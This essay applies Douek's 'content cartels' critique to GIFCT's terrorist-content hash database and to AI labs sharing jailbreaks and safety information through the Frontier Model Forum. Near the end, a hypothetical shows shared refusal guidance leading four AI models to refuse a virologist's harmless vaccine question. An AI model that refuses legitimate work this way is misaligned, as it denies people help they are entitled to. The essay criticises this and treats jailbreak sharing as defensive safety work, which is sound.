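# Evelyn Douek's "content cartels" critique and AI safety coordination between companies

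## What is a content cartel, and what did Douek think was wrong with one?

The term "content cartel" comes from *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Her main example is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 and which runs a shared database for finding terrorist content. The essay is about social media, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Several of the largest developers now share safety information through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and outsiders can ask the same questions about it that Douek asked about GIFCT.

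"Cartel" is a term from antitrust law, which protects competition, in the United States chiefly by forbidding agreements that restrain trade. Price-fixing cartels operate in secret, but companies boast of the arrangements that Douek, now an assistant professor at Stanford Law School, had in mind, and politicians ask for more of them. She defines content cartels as "arrangements between platforms to work together to remove content or actors from their services ...", where "actors" means users. Much of her criticism concerns the lack of adequate oversight. An arrangement falls outside her definition if an independent body can properly check what the companies remove together.

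### How companies share a blocklist without sharing the content

The oldest of these arrangements rest on hashing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US civil liberties group, described the usual process in a comment on a dispute about a Facebook post:

1. A company picks out an image it wants to catch, for instance because a user reported it and a reviewer agreed.
2. Software computes the image's hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint.
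3. The same software computes a hash for each new upload, or for posts already on the site.
4. The software compares the hashes. A match means that the new file is almost certainly the same image.

With a shared database, the company also puts the hash where other companies can check their own uploads against it, without sharing the image itself.

Some hashes find only exact copies, while others, called perceptual hashes, also find slightly altered ones. GIFCT accepts both. The best-known perceptual tool, PhotoDNA, originally converted a picture to black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading of each square. Perceptual hashes can still match a picture after it has been watermarked or rotated, but they often fail when text is laid across it.

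Matching can find only content that a reviewer has already added to the database. It also cannot take context into account, because a massacre video produces the same hash whether a supporter posts it in admiration or a human rights group posts it as evidence. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. As GIFCT explained in its first *Transparency Report* (2019), a member learns what a hash stands for only when it finds a match on its own service. This keeps propaganda from circulating among the companies, but it also means that a member could read the whole list and learn little beyond the labels.

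### From child abuse images to hate speech

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. Nonprofits such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain run the databases. Facebook adopted the tool in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Douek accepts the common view that this is a success, since the material is harmful in every context and nearly everyone agrees on what it is. Accidents still happened. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions, and British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry. Most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia at all.

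Terrorist material came next, though the companies were reluctant at first. In June 2016 one technology executive told the *Washington Post* that once governments heard of a central database of terrorism images, "they would all come knocking". On 5 December the four companies announced one anyway, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*. They changed their minds because European legislators, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, had threatened to regulate companies that did not act "voluntarily". The database was working by the spring of 2017 and held more than 40,000 hashes by the end of that year, according to Google's *Update on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*.

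Then, on 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked worshippers at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. In the first day, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed another 300,000 after users had posted them, so its filter missed about one in five of these copies. GIFCT announced in *Industry Cooperation* (2019) that its members had shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. Governments asked for more of this cooperation. By July the database had doubled in six months to over 200,000 hashes, and GIFCT was extending it to web links (GIFCT, 2019). The companies also wrote a crisis procedure, which they first used in October after a shooting in Halle, Germany, sharing hashes for 36 distinct videos. GIFCT (2019) judged that the Halle footage had much less impact online than the Christchurch footage.

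Around February 2020, when the essay appeared, thirteen companies could use GIFCT's database, including Reddit and Snap. The founders had limited it to material about organisations on the United Nations terrorist sanctions lists, with an exception for footage and manifestos from attacks such as Christchurch. The member that added a hash also chose its label. In GIFCT's figures for mid-2019, 85.5 per cent of the content was labelled "glorification of terrorist acts" and 0.4 per cent was labelled as imminent threats. Brittan Heller of Harvard's Carr Center, who interviewed people close to the organisation in 2019, wrote in *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing* (2019) that one of the four main member companies ran the database, that governments reportedly could not see what was in it, that no outsider audited it, and that people whose posts it caught had no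 right of appeal.

Douek saw the same model spreading to subjects on which there is less agreement. Covert influence campaigns run across many sites at once (investigators traced one suspected Russian operation through more than 30 platforms and nine languages), and by 2019 Facebook, Twitter and Google were alerting one another and removing linked accounts at about the same time. Researchers at Stanford wanted a permanent body for this work, with protection from antitrust law and outside oversight. Others proposed a GIFCT-style database for deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos, though hardly anyone had begun to decide which ones should be removed. A US congressman, Ro Khanna, suggested that companies might also pool information on hate speech. The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already used the term "censorship creep" for a tool built for one kind of speech being used on another.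 Douek adds that cooperation spreads in the same way, with companies that might have competed to build the best filter choosing instead to enforce common rules.

### The case for letting platforms work together

Despite its title, much of the essay defends cooperation, because a company that removes harmful content from its own site may only move the problem to another. When the messaging service Telegram expelled accounts linked to Islamic State, they went to Riot, and when Riot expelled them they went to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. Pinterest acted against false claims about vaccines and found that its users could link to the same claims on other sites.

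The neighbouring platform is often too small to build its own moderation tools. YouTube spent over $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations, a sum no start-up can match. Douek's best example is JustPaste.it, a free text-sharing site that a young Polish man, Mariusz Żurawek, ran by himself. The site became popular with supporters of Islamic State. Żurawek had no good way to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove all Arabic from the site. Access to the GIFCT database gave him a narrower tool, so in this instance joining the supposed cartel protected a great deal of lawful speech. GIFCT's founders made a similar case on its first anniversary, stressing their help to companies with fewer resources (Stabile 2025, *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*).

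She also doubts that competition would fix the problems with online speech. False rumours and incitement flourish on WhatsApp, which has no algorithm to promote them. Firms that compete harder for attention may show users more extreme material, and in a market of many small sites, nobody can remove illegal content everywhere. Douek differs here from some of the critics she cites. In *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*, a 2019 article in *Wired*, Llansó objected to central control of content in itself, arguing that the internet supports free expression because it is decentralised. Douek shares Llansó's complaints about secrecy but thinks that decentralisation also harms people.

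### Four costs

Douek's first objection is that content cartels further reduce accountability. A single platform's decisions are already hard to challenge, and when several platforms act on a shared list, a user cannot tell who made the decision. Nobody outside GIFCT's member companies knew what the database contained or which company had added any given item. The members replied that each company judged every match independently. Douek argues in a footnote that this was inconsistent with their advertising how much the database achieved, and notes that they had released nothing on how often one member rejected another's judgement. A few months later, GIFCT (2020) disclosed that members had been able to label a hash as disputed since 2019, but it gave no figures for how often they did so.

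To see how the mechanism could go wrong, suppose a television station posts a report on a bombing that includes ten seconds of the attackers' own footage. A hurried reviewer at Platform A mistakes the clip for propaganda, removes it and adds its hash to the shared database. Platform B has a large staff, so a person reviews the match and leaves the report up. Platforms C and D are small and block every match automatically. The station appeals to A, which restores the clip. But the hash is still in the database, so C and D keep blocking the report, as will any company that joins later. The station may never learn why. B can mark the entry as disputed, but that helps only if C and D have set their systems to act on that label.

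Something similar happened within Meta, Facebook's parent company. In January 2022 Facebook removed a Colombian user's cartoon of police beating a man, 16 months after the user posted it, because a reviewer had wrongly added the picture to Meta's bank of banned images. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions, found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98 per cent of those appeals had succeeded. Meta still left the picture in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta had full access to its own records, whereas with a shared database the company that hears an appeal may not be the one that made the entry.

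Douek's own evidence of error is less direct. She cites the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of war crimes and had lost more than a hundred thousand videos to YouTube's deletions. She also cites a French police unit that in 2019 sent the Internet Archive a list of over 500 pages of "terrorist propaganda", which included the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. These are bad mistakes, but she does not trace either of them to GIFCT, and she documents no case of a wrong GIFCT hash spreading from one company to the next. She could answer that outsiders had no means of finding one. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a technical study from the Center for Democracy & Technology, still described the database as closed to independent review. The answer is fair, but it leaves the size of the harm unknown.

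Her next worry is that collaboration can create a "false patina of legitimacy", because companies can look responsible by announcing that they are working together, whether or not the work is any good. She points to the Global Network Initiative, which Google and Yahoo helped to found in 2008 after scandals over their conduct in China, and which audits its members' respect for privacy and free expression. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance showed that those audits had missed much of the data that member companies were passing to the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned. Her other example is the 800 Christchurch hashes. The number sounded impressive, but outsiders could not tell what share of the circulating versions it represented, or whether some of the 800 were news reports containing a few seconds of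 the footage. Technical language adds to the impression of legitimacy, because "hashing" sounds like measurement even though people decide what to hash.

Cooperation also gives more power to those who already have it. When a large member labels something as glorification of terrorism, a category Douek calls notoriously vague, smaller members are formally free to disagree, but most can't afford to have someone review the material. Governments gain power too. Facebook applies US terrorist designations around the world, to users whose own governments had no part in them. She adds that Facebook and Twitter remove Islamic State supporters more often than white supremacists in the United States because the US government has no equivalent list of white supremacist groups.

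The last harm she describes is a false appearance of consensus. If ten sites ban the same thing, a reader will suppose that ten sets of people thought about it and agreed, when one of them may have decided for all. She gives no example here, but an earlier passage of the essay provides one. In August 2018 Apple removed the podcasts of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Mark Zuckerberg heard the news and decided, at three in the morning in a hotel room, to ban Jones from Facebook, and other companies followed. This illustrates her worry about false consensus, but it fits her definition of a content cartel less well, because nothing in her account suggests that the companies had arranged anything. They seem to have watched one another and acted when it was safe. Even very good oversight of GIFCT would not have affected these bans.

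The legal scholar James Grimmelmann wrote the essay's main published review in April 2021 for Jotwell, The Journal of Things We Like (Lots). Readers should expect praise from a journal with that name, and Grimmelmann calls the essay "careful and thoughtful" and even-handed. He states the point about power more sharply than Douek does: a person silenced by one platform can normally go to another, but joint removal takes away that option. He also extends her history, noting that technology companies have long worked together against spam and security threats, often with police involvement, in ways that amount to joint decisions about content. He adds that platforms that judge users together may come to want information about what those users do elsewhere on the internet, which would extend their cooperation from removal to surveillance.

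### When to cooperate, and on what terms

Douek considers a simple rule, that companies should cooperate only where the category is well defined and needs no value judgement, and rejects it because no category passes. She sorts cases along a scale. At one end is content that is illegal and fairly definable, and that small platforms cannot find without tools they could never build themselves. Child abuse images belong there, and perhaps footage of extreme violence such as the Christchurch video. Cooperation is useful for these, given proper oversight. At the other end are questions of pure policy about lawful and disputed speech: what to do about Alex Jones, or about a politician's ugly but legal post. Here she wants each company to make its own rules and defend them in public, which goes further than a demand for oversight. For everything in between she lists what one would need to find out:

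- how common the content is
- how accurate the detection technology is
- whether small platforms could afford to develop similar tools
- how much harm the content threatens
- how contestable the category is, and above all whether it takes in political speech and other speech that the law ordinarily protects strongly

Until somebody has done that research, she would not encourage opaque, improvised cooperation on the middle cases.

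The test is hard to reconcile with GIFCT's database. Douek gives "glorification of terrorism" as an example of a matter that companies should not settle behind a joint "consensus", and by GIFCT's own count that label covered about 170,000 of its 200,000 entries. The conflict is milder than it looks, because the material also had to concern a group on the UN lists, and because the database is a shared tool, which she criticizes less than a shared policy. She does not work through this case, but on a strict reading, her argument implies that GIFCT should have become smaller as well as more open.

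Douek first calls for oversight with real power. Independent experts and civil society groups must be able to demand information and warn of problems, and governments that push companies to cooperate should also require human rights audits. She would tie the rules to international human rights standards as well, which outsiders can interpret and debate without a company's permission.

Published figures should be checkable by an auditor and should reward the right behaviour. GIFCT's first transparency report was about 1,500 words long, and its headline number was the count of hashes, which encourages members to add entries but not to make sure they are correct. Douek grants that disclosure can help bad actors evade detection and can put privacy at risk. Companies also gain little from it. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google all removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against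 protesters in Hong Kong. Only Twitter released its data. Researchers found innocent users among the accounts it had removed, and Twitter received most of the criticism.

Douek argues that appeals should extend to the shared database. "If there is centralized censorship, there should be centralized remediation," she writes. In the invented case above, the station's successful appeal at Platform A would then also clear its report at Platforms C and D. A central process might leave some users better off, since many small sites have no meaningful appeals system. The Center for Democracy & Technology later asked Meta to do something similar for its own systems by telling users when a match caused a removal and letting them contest the database entry as well as the takedown.

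Finally, Douek wants smaller members to have a real part in deciding what the technology looks for, so that the large companies that supply it don't make all the decisions. She likes the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that lets its customers adjust its scanning tool for child abuse images to their own needs. She concedes that all this could make agreements slower and more expensive. GIFCT's members had promised in September 2019 to turn it into an independent body, but they gave no details or timetable, so Douek thought it impossible to say whether real oversight would follow.

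## Did GIFCT fix the problems she identified?

GIFCT fixed some of them. It became an independent nonprofit with its own staff in 2020 and has since published rules for its database, expanded its annual reports and set up a committee of outside advisers. But only member companies can look inside the database, and a user whose post matches an entry still has no way to challenge the entry itself.

GIFCT is also much larger than it was when Douek described it. At that time, thirteen companies could use the database. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025) reports 33 members. In 2025 seven more companies joined, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, while X (formerly Twitter), one of the four founders, left to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of that year, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), and 44 by November 2026 (GIFCT,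 2026).

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, twelve times as many as in mid-2019. The number of hashes overstates the amount of material, because one video can have several hashes made with different tools. At the end of 2024, GIFCT counted 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

### What goes into the database

GIFCT's inclusion rules, which it calls a taxonomy, cover who produced the material, what kind of terrorist or violent extremist behaviour it relates to, and what form it takes (image, video, PDF or web link). After a 2021 review that drew on outside experts and member companies, GIFCT formally added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host qualifying material to the rules.

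The database has grown in size and scope, although Douek's argument suggested it should be smaller. The wider scope does address her complaint about relying on government lists, since GIFCT cites a bias towards Islamist extremism as one reason for changing the rules. An attacker's video now qualifies because of what the attacker did, so a white supremacist's livestream of an attack can be included even if no government has listed him.

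Each hash carries labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour involved. Other members can record whether they agree with the labels and whether the item belongs in the database. GIFCT says this feedback helps to refine future assessments, which is a weaker promise than removing wrong entries.

### Independent oversight

Douek wanted outsiders who could demand information, but GIFCT's Operating Board consists of the three remaining founders (Meta, Microsoft and YouTube) and up to two companies that the members elect each year. Member companies also fund GIFCT. The founders and other board members have contributed from the start, and the rest began in 2021, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*. In May 2022 the newsletter New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* questioned whether a body with this structure had the power or the incentive to challenge its members.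 It added that membership gives companies a convenient excuse, because they can cite it as proof that they have met their responsibilities. This is close to Douek's worry about a false appearance of legitimacy.

Outsiders advise GIFCT through the Independent Advisory Committee, which includes civil society groups, governments and international bodies. In the committee's first terms of reference, GIFCT (2021) asked it to promote transparency and to "provide accountability" for GIFCT's work. GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026) define the committee's purpose as guiding the board, including through an annual report. The committee also meets each quarter, before the board does, to give advice. GIFCT's *Governance* page does not mention any power to demand records, inspect the database or block a decision. The board periodically reviews the committee's membership, which gives the companies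 a say in who oversees them.

The committee has been willing to complain. In its first formal annual report, covering 2022 and 2023, it supported GIFCT's mission but described difficulties in its relationship with both the organisation and the board. GIFCT (2024) published the report, and the board published a reply. An advisory body that existed only for show would probably not have written that, but the committee could do nothing stronger than complain. Jonathan Russell, who became chair in October 2025, works for the Violence Prevention Network and previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta. GIFCT (2025) disclosed this when it announced his appointment.

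In autumn 2026, GIFCT began to replace the committee with an Independent Advisory Council. It announced the council on its *News & Updates* page on 18 November and described the change as a move to a more flexible and "expertise-driven" model. In August, GIFCT's *Governance* page had listed ten names under civil society for the old committee, apart from the chair and vice-chairs. By November it listed three, alongside six governments and two intergovernmental bodies, although GIFCT's own rules call for a civil society majority. GIFCT gave no reason on the page for the drop, though the handover may explain it. The new council is also advisory, at least in name.

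GIFCT also commissioned a human rights impact assessment from the consultancy BSR in its first year as an independent organisation, and published it in July 2021. One recommendation led to the elected board seats, which two companies took up for 2026, more than four years later. GIFCT's list of progress on the assessment also includes wider contact with international bodies, a human rights workshop for members and more human rights support for companies that want to join. In 2025 BSR and GIFCT reviewed the human rights practices of five companies. None of these measures lets an outsider check what is in the database, though they may well improve how members behave.

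### Figures that an auditor could check

Outsiders can now see much more of GIFCT's activity than Douek could. GIFCT's 2025 report, its seventh, runs to more than 50 pages and is far more detailed than the first, though its headline number is still the count of hashes, a measure Douek criticised. The 2024 report has a chapter on the composition of the database, and the 2023 report (GIFCT, 2024) has sections on labels, members' feedback on hashes and requests from law enforcement. GIFCT also posts a public notice when an attack triggers its crisis procedure, as it did five times between 18 September and 21 October 2026, after attacks in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia.

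Outsiders can't check the figures against the database entries, because GIFCT gives access only to member companies. Excluding governments protects the database from political interference but also prevents a public regulator from inspecting it. The closest thing to an outside check was a project with START, a US terrorism research consortium, which produced recommendations on the database's transparency and accuracy. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned to carry these out during 2025. The project gave useful advice on method, but an audit would require someone to sample the entries, review the original material and publish what share of it broke the rules.

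### Appeals

GIFCT's entry requirements help users somewhat, though less than Douek asked for. A company that wants to join must be able to receive and act on user appeals and must explain publicly how to make one. The appeals requirement has some value because many small sites had no meaningful appeals system when Douek wrote. Applicants must also publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. Three companies produced their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with GIFCT's membership programme.

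However, an appeal to one company does not extend to the entry in the shared database. GIFCT refers questions about specific content to its member companies because, it says, hashes cannot practically be reversed. This would prevent GIFCT from showing a user the picture behind an entry, but it could still help a user who already has the file by hashing it and looking for a match. A better objection to such a service is that propagandists could use it to test altered copies until one no longer matched. GIFCT could limit this risk by accepting requests only after a member had removed the post, or by leaving the check to a trusted third party.

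### The power of smaller members

The elected seats are GIFCT's clearest concession to companies outside the founding group. Members chose Discord and Twitch for 2026, and GIFCT (2025) presented the result as a way to bring the membership's diversity into the board's decisions. Neither company is small in the way JustPaste.it was, and Amazon owns Twitch. The three founders can also outvote them. In November 2026 GIFCT was opening another elected seat, which would leave the founders with half of a six-member board.

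Staff to review matches matter more to a small company than votes. GIFCT now helps applicants write policies and alerts them to terrorist material on their services. But participants in a 2025 discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, whose audits Douek had criticised, still thought that smaller platforms were less able to check shared signals and that this could make wrongful removals more likely. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), the Initiative's summary of that discussion, reports no error rates or individual cases, so it is evidence of what informed people fear but not of the scale of the problem.

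### Pressure to share more

Some critics want GIFCT to go further in the direction that worried Douek. In 2020 the Counter Extremism Project's *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* accused the industry of failing to set clear common standards for removing extremist content. New Public noted that the database only identifies matches, and companies don't have to act on them. Douek sees that freedom as one of the few protections against a mistaken entry. Requiring companies to remove every match would make the database more effective against propaganda, but it would also spread each error further.

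Governments may push in the same direction. Speakers at the Global Network Initiative's discussion said governments were taking more interest in these databases, through regulation and direct requests for access. They warned that vague legal definitions of terrorism could turn the databases into tools of repression. Companies are also starting to exchange usernames and other identifiers as well as hashes. A wrong username could do more harm than a wrong hash, which blocks one item, because the person could lose every account. The participants expected such mistakes to harm Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages more than others.

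Proposed safeguards included human review of high-risk signals, limits on bulk downloads, independent oversight and a way for people to contest removals. The Global Network Initiative credits GIFCT with human rights assessments, advisory bodies and regular reporting, so its assessment is more favourable than a strict application of Douek's tests would produce. One participant argued that not using hash databases at all probably poses greater risks to human rights than using them. Douek would probably agree about child abuse images. The claim is harder to judge for terrorist content because nobody has published how often the database entries are wrong.

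### The US antitrust complaint

US antitrust enforcers have separately attacked content moderation. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public for information on "technology platform censorship", which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "not just un-American" but "potentially illegal". Gilman and Sperry (2025) explain in *Content Moderation and Antitrust* that such a request compels nobody to answer and is not a law enforcement action. They also consider it slanted, because the FTC asked to hear from users whom platforms had banned or demonetised but not from users who had benefited from moderation.

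In July 2025 the Department of Justice filed a statement in a private antitrust suit against several major news publishers. The department took no position on the facts, but noted that antitrust law protects competition in quality as well as price. In June the FTC had allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. That order concerns advertisers' spending and has no direct bearing on a shared database.

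The quality argument has a precedent in a 1965 decision, in which a federal appeals court upheld an FTC case against macaroni makers who had agreed to limit the amount of semolina, the best and most expensive ingredient, in their products. The court treated this as a form of price fixing. Gilman and Sperry doubt that the reasoning carries over to moderation, because people can rarely put an objective value on a single feature of a product. Buyers agreed that semolina made better macaroni, but a removal that one user regards as censorship may be the reason another user stays. Gilman and Sperry found no precedent for treating private content moderation as an antitrust violation, and the standard treatises do not appear to discuss it.

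Gilman and Sperry also reply that an antitrust case against moderation would probably violate the First Amendment. The amendment protects a private publisher's choice of what to carry, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as the same kind of activity. Berin Szóka, the president of the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the case law and also found nothing that justified applying competition law to moderation. The First Amendment defence seems stronger for a company that sets its own rules than for competitors that agree on rules together.

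Douek's complaint does not depend on how that dispute ends. In its inquiry, the FTC was concerned that companies suppress speech and weaken competition, whether they act alone or together. Douek doubts that more competition would help, and she wants some joint removal to continue under supervision. If a court broke up GIFCT, small sites would lose the tool that spared JustPaste.it from removing all Arabic content. Antitrust pressure could also make her remedies harder to achieve. Members can defend themselves by saying that each company judges every match independently, and a central appeals body whose rulings bound them all would weaken that defence.

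## Do the same criticisms apply to AI labs that share safety information?

The criticisms apply in part, most strongly where AI developers jointly decide what their models should refuse and least where they warn one another about security flaws. Nobody appears to have explicitly applied Douek's essay to AI developers, so the comparison is an analogy. The nearest equivalent is *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), though it focuses on market competition rather than oversight, Douek's main concern. It listed prices, release dates, performance metrics and evaluations as things AI companies could collude on. It left open whether the new Frontier Model Forum would tend towards collusion or cooperation, and suggested that competition regulators explain which safety agreements they permit.

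### What the Forum's members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a nonprofit with the US tax status used for trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, a board of members' representatives oversees it, and it does not lobby. The six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are all company officials, several of them heads of policy. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which is small for a body with such rich members.

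In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning ways past a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) or tampering with its training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could act dangerously on its own

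Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum announced that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

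In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs. US authorities estimate that this costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The companies can argue that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but they would want to stop the copying even if every copy were safe. Douek warned that cooperation spreads from one purpose to the next, and the Forum, which was founded to manage risks to the public, has begun to protect its members' income as well.

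Sharing information about distillation may also come closest to her definition, which covers the removal of "actors" as well as content. To stop distillation, a company generally has to find the accounts responsible and close them. If one company wrongly accused a researcher and closed their accounts, and the other two did the same, the researcher would lose access to three of the leading models at once. No such case is publicly known. The Frontier Model Forum lists "threat actor profiling" among the permitted uses of shared information but doesn't explain what members may do to the people they profile.

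### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know less about the Frontier Model Forum's sharing than they knew about GIFCT's when Douek wrote. GIFCT at least published a count of hashes by label, whereas the Forum gave no figures in its update. Readers cannot tell how many flaws members reported, how quickly other members fixed them, or whether any reports were wrong.

The members have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Anyone can use a published jailbreak, and an account of how a model helped with a pathogen could do far more damage than a leaked propaganda video. But that reason does not apply to totals, response times or error rates. In a March 2025 brief on biological safety tests, the Forum separated the results that companies should make public from those they should show only to trusted experts and those they should keep private. It could sort information about its own sharing the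 same way.

Governments may not receive the shared information either. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, but without such a duty, six competitors could learn of a dangerous capability before any public authority did. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed instead that such findings go to US government agencies as well as to other companies. The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing with governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do so.

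Outsiders can check a company's work without publishing everything they see. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and saw a lot of confidential evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know what they are taking on trust and from whom, though they must still take a lot on trust. The Forum's published account of its sharing describes no comparable review.

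Outsiders also have trouble getting information in. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen when his organisation reports a flaw, but they dispute its severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. If a member reports the same flaw to the Forum, an outside researcher has no obvious way to learn what the other five companies did about it.

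### Whether membership lends unearned credit

A company needs a record of safety to join the Frontier Model Forum. An earlier version of the rules, in the Forum's *Membership*, required applicants to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release, and to provide at least three years of financial support. By granting membership, AI companies therefore in effect certify one another's good conduct.

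Forum membership may be worth something as a certificate, but it does not guarantee strong safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, judged that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Of the five companies it named, all but xAI were Forum members, so membership did not clearly separate the careful companies from the rest.

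The Forum deserves some of the credit it gets. Its founding members and philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages and which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant supported a test of 322 questions on practical virology problems. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test, and outsiders can examine it and judge whether it is any good, which was impossible with the 800 Christchurch hashes.

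### Setting standards for everyone else

Douek worried that small platforms would follow decisions made by large ones. This is less of a problem inside the Forum than at GIFCT, since all six members are large companies that can afford their own safety staff. The imbalance is between members and non-members. To qualify, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, so a university laboratory or a start-up that adapts other companies' models cannot join.

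These outsiders may still be affected by what the members agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's hacking ability calls for extra precautions, based on discussions among experts at the member firms. An earlier brief did the same for biology. Neither document is binding, but a regulator or insurer looking for a standard would find few others as detailed. The Forum has also sent comments to US agencies that are writing guidance.

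Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly plan to go further and launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would follow the example of FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and Douek would care most about that supervision. The labs initially wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

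Government involvement would not have guaranteed openness. In 2026, the White House kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret. The companies that had read it were mainly large ones, and most developers of open-source models had not seen it. A coalition from left and right called for its publication, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

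Common standards can also help outsiders. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the scores that security researchers give software flaws. It covers how much a jailbreak lets a user do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity scale that it worked on with partner companies. If a lab called a flaw trivial, a researcher in Gleave's position could point to its score on a public scale. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the labs decided the final scores.

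### A question that every model refuses

The last of the four problems Douek identifies is a false appearance of agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's reports carry some risk of this because they describe the industry as a whole. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, offers a "field-wide perspective" and does not describe any one company's methods. A reader cannot tell from such a report whether all six members follow a practice or only one does and the other five don't object. Readers can compare the frameworks that companies publish themselves, but they cannot make that comparison for the Forum's work on dual-use prompts, which is the closest parallel to GIFCT's database.

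Dual-use prompts are questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone building a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum has used information its members shared to write guidance on how models should respond to these prompts and to build datasets for testing. It hoped to release more about this work later in 2026. On 10 September, its *Publications* page listed nothing on the subject.

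The contents are not public, but guidance of this kind usually describes which questions a model should answer in full, answer in general terms or refuse, and the dataset usually contains sample questions. A company typically puts these questions to its model, counts the responses that depart from the guidance, and adjusts the model's training or a separate filter until fewer do. The Forum's rules allow members to use shared information in this way and to generate new training examples from it.

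An error in shared sample refusals could spread further than a wrong entry in a hash database, because a model trained on those samples will also refuse similar questions. One badly judged sample can lead the model to refuse many questions that nobody reviewed, and there is no single entry to delete.

Suppose a biologist at a veterinary institute wants to know why the weakened virus in a poultry vaccine has stopped growing in her cell cultures. Months earlier, a working group concerned about biological weapons labeled sample questions about restoring the growth of weakened viruses as ones to refuse. Three companies trained their models on the samples, and a fourth used them to build a filter. All four models refuse to help her. She looks up one company's published rules and learns only that its model withholds detailed help with dangerous pathogens. When she complains, that company agrees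 that her question is harmless and exempts her account, but the other three models still refuse. Because the guidance is confidential, neither she nor the companies' support staff can trace the refusals to the working group.

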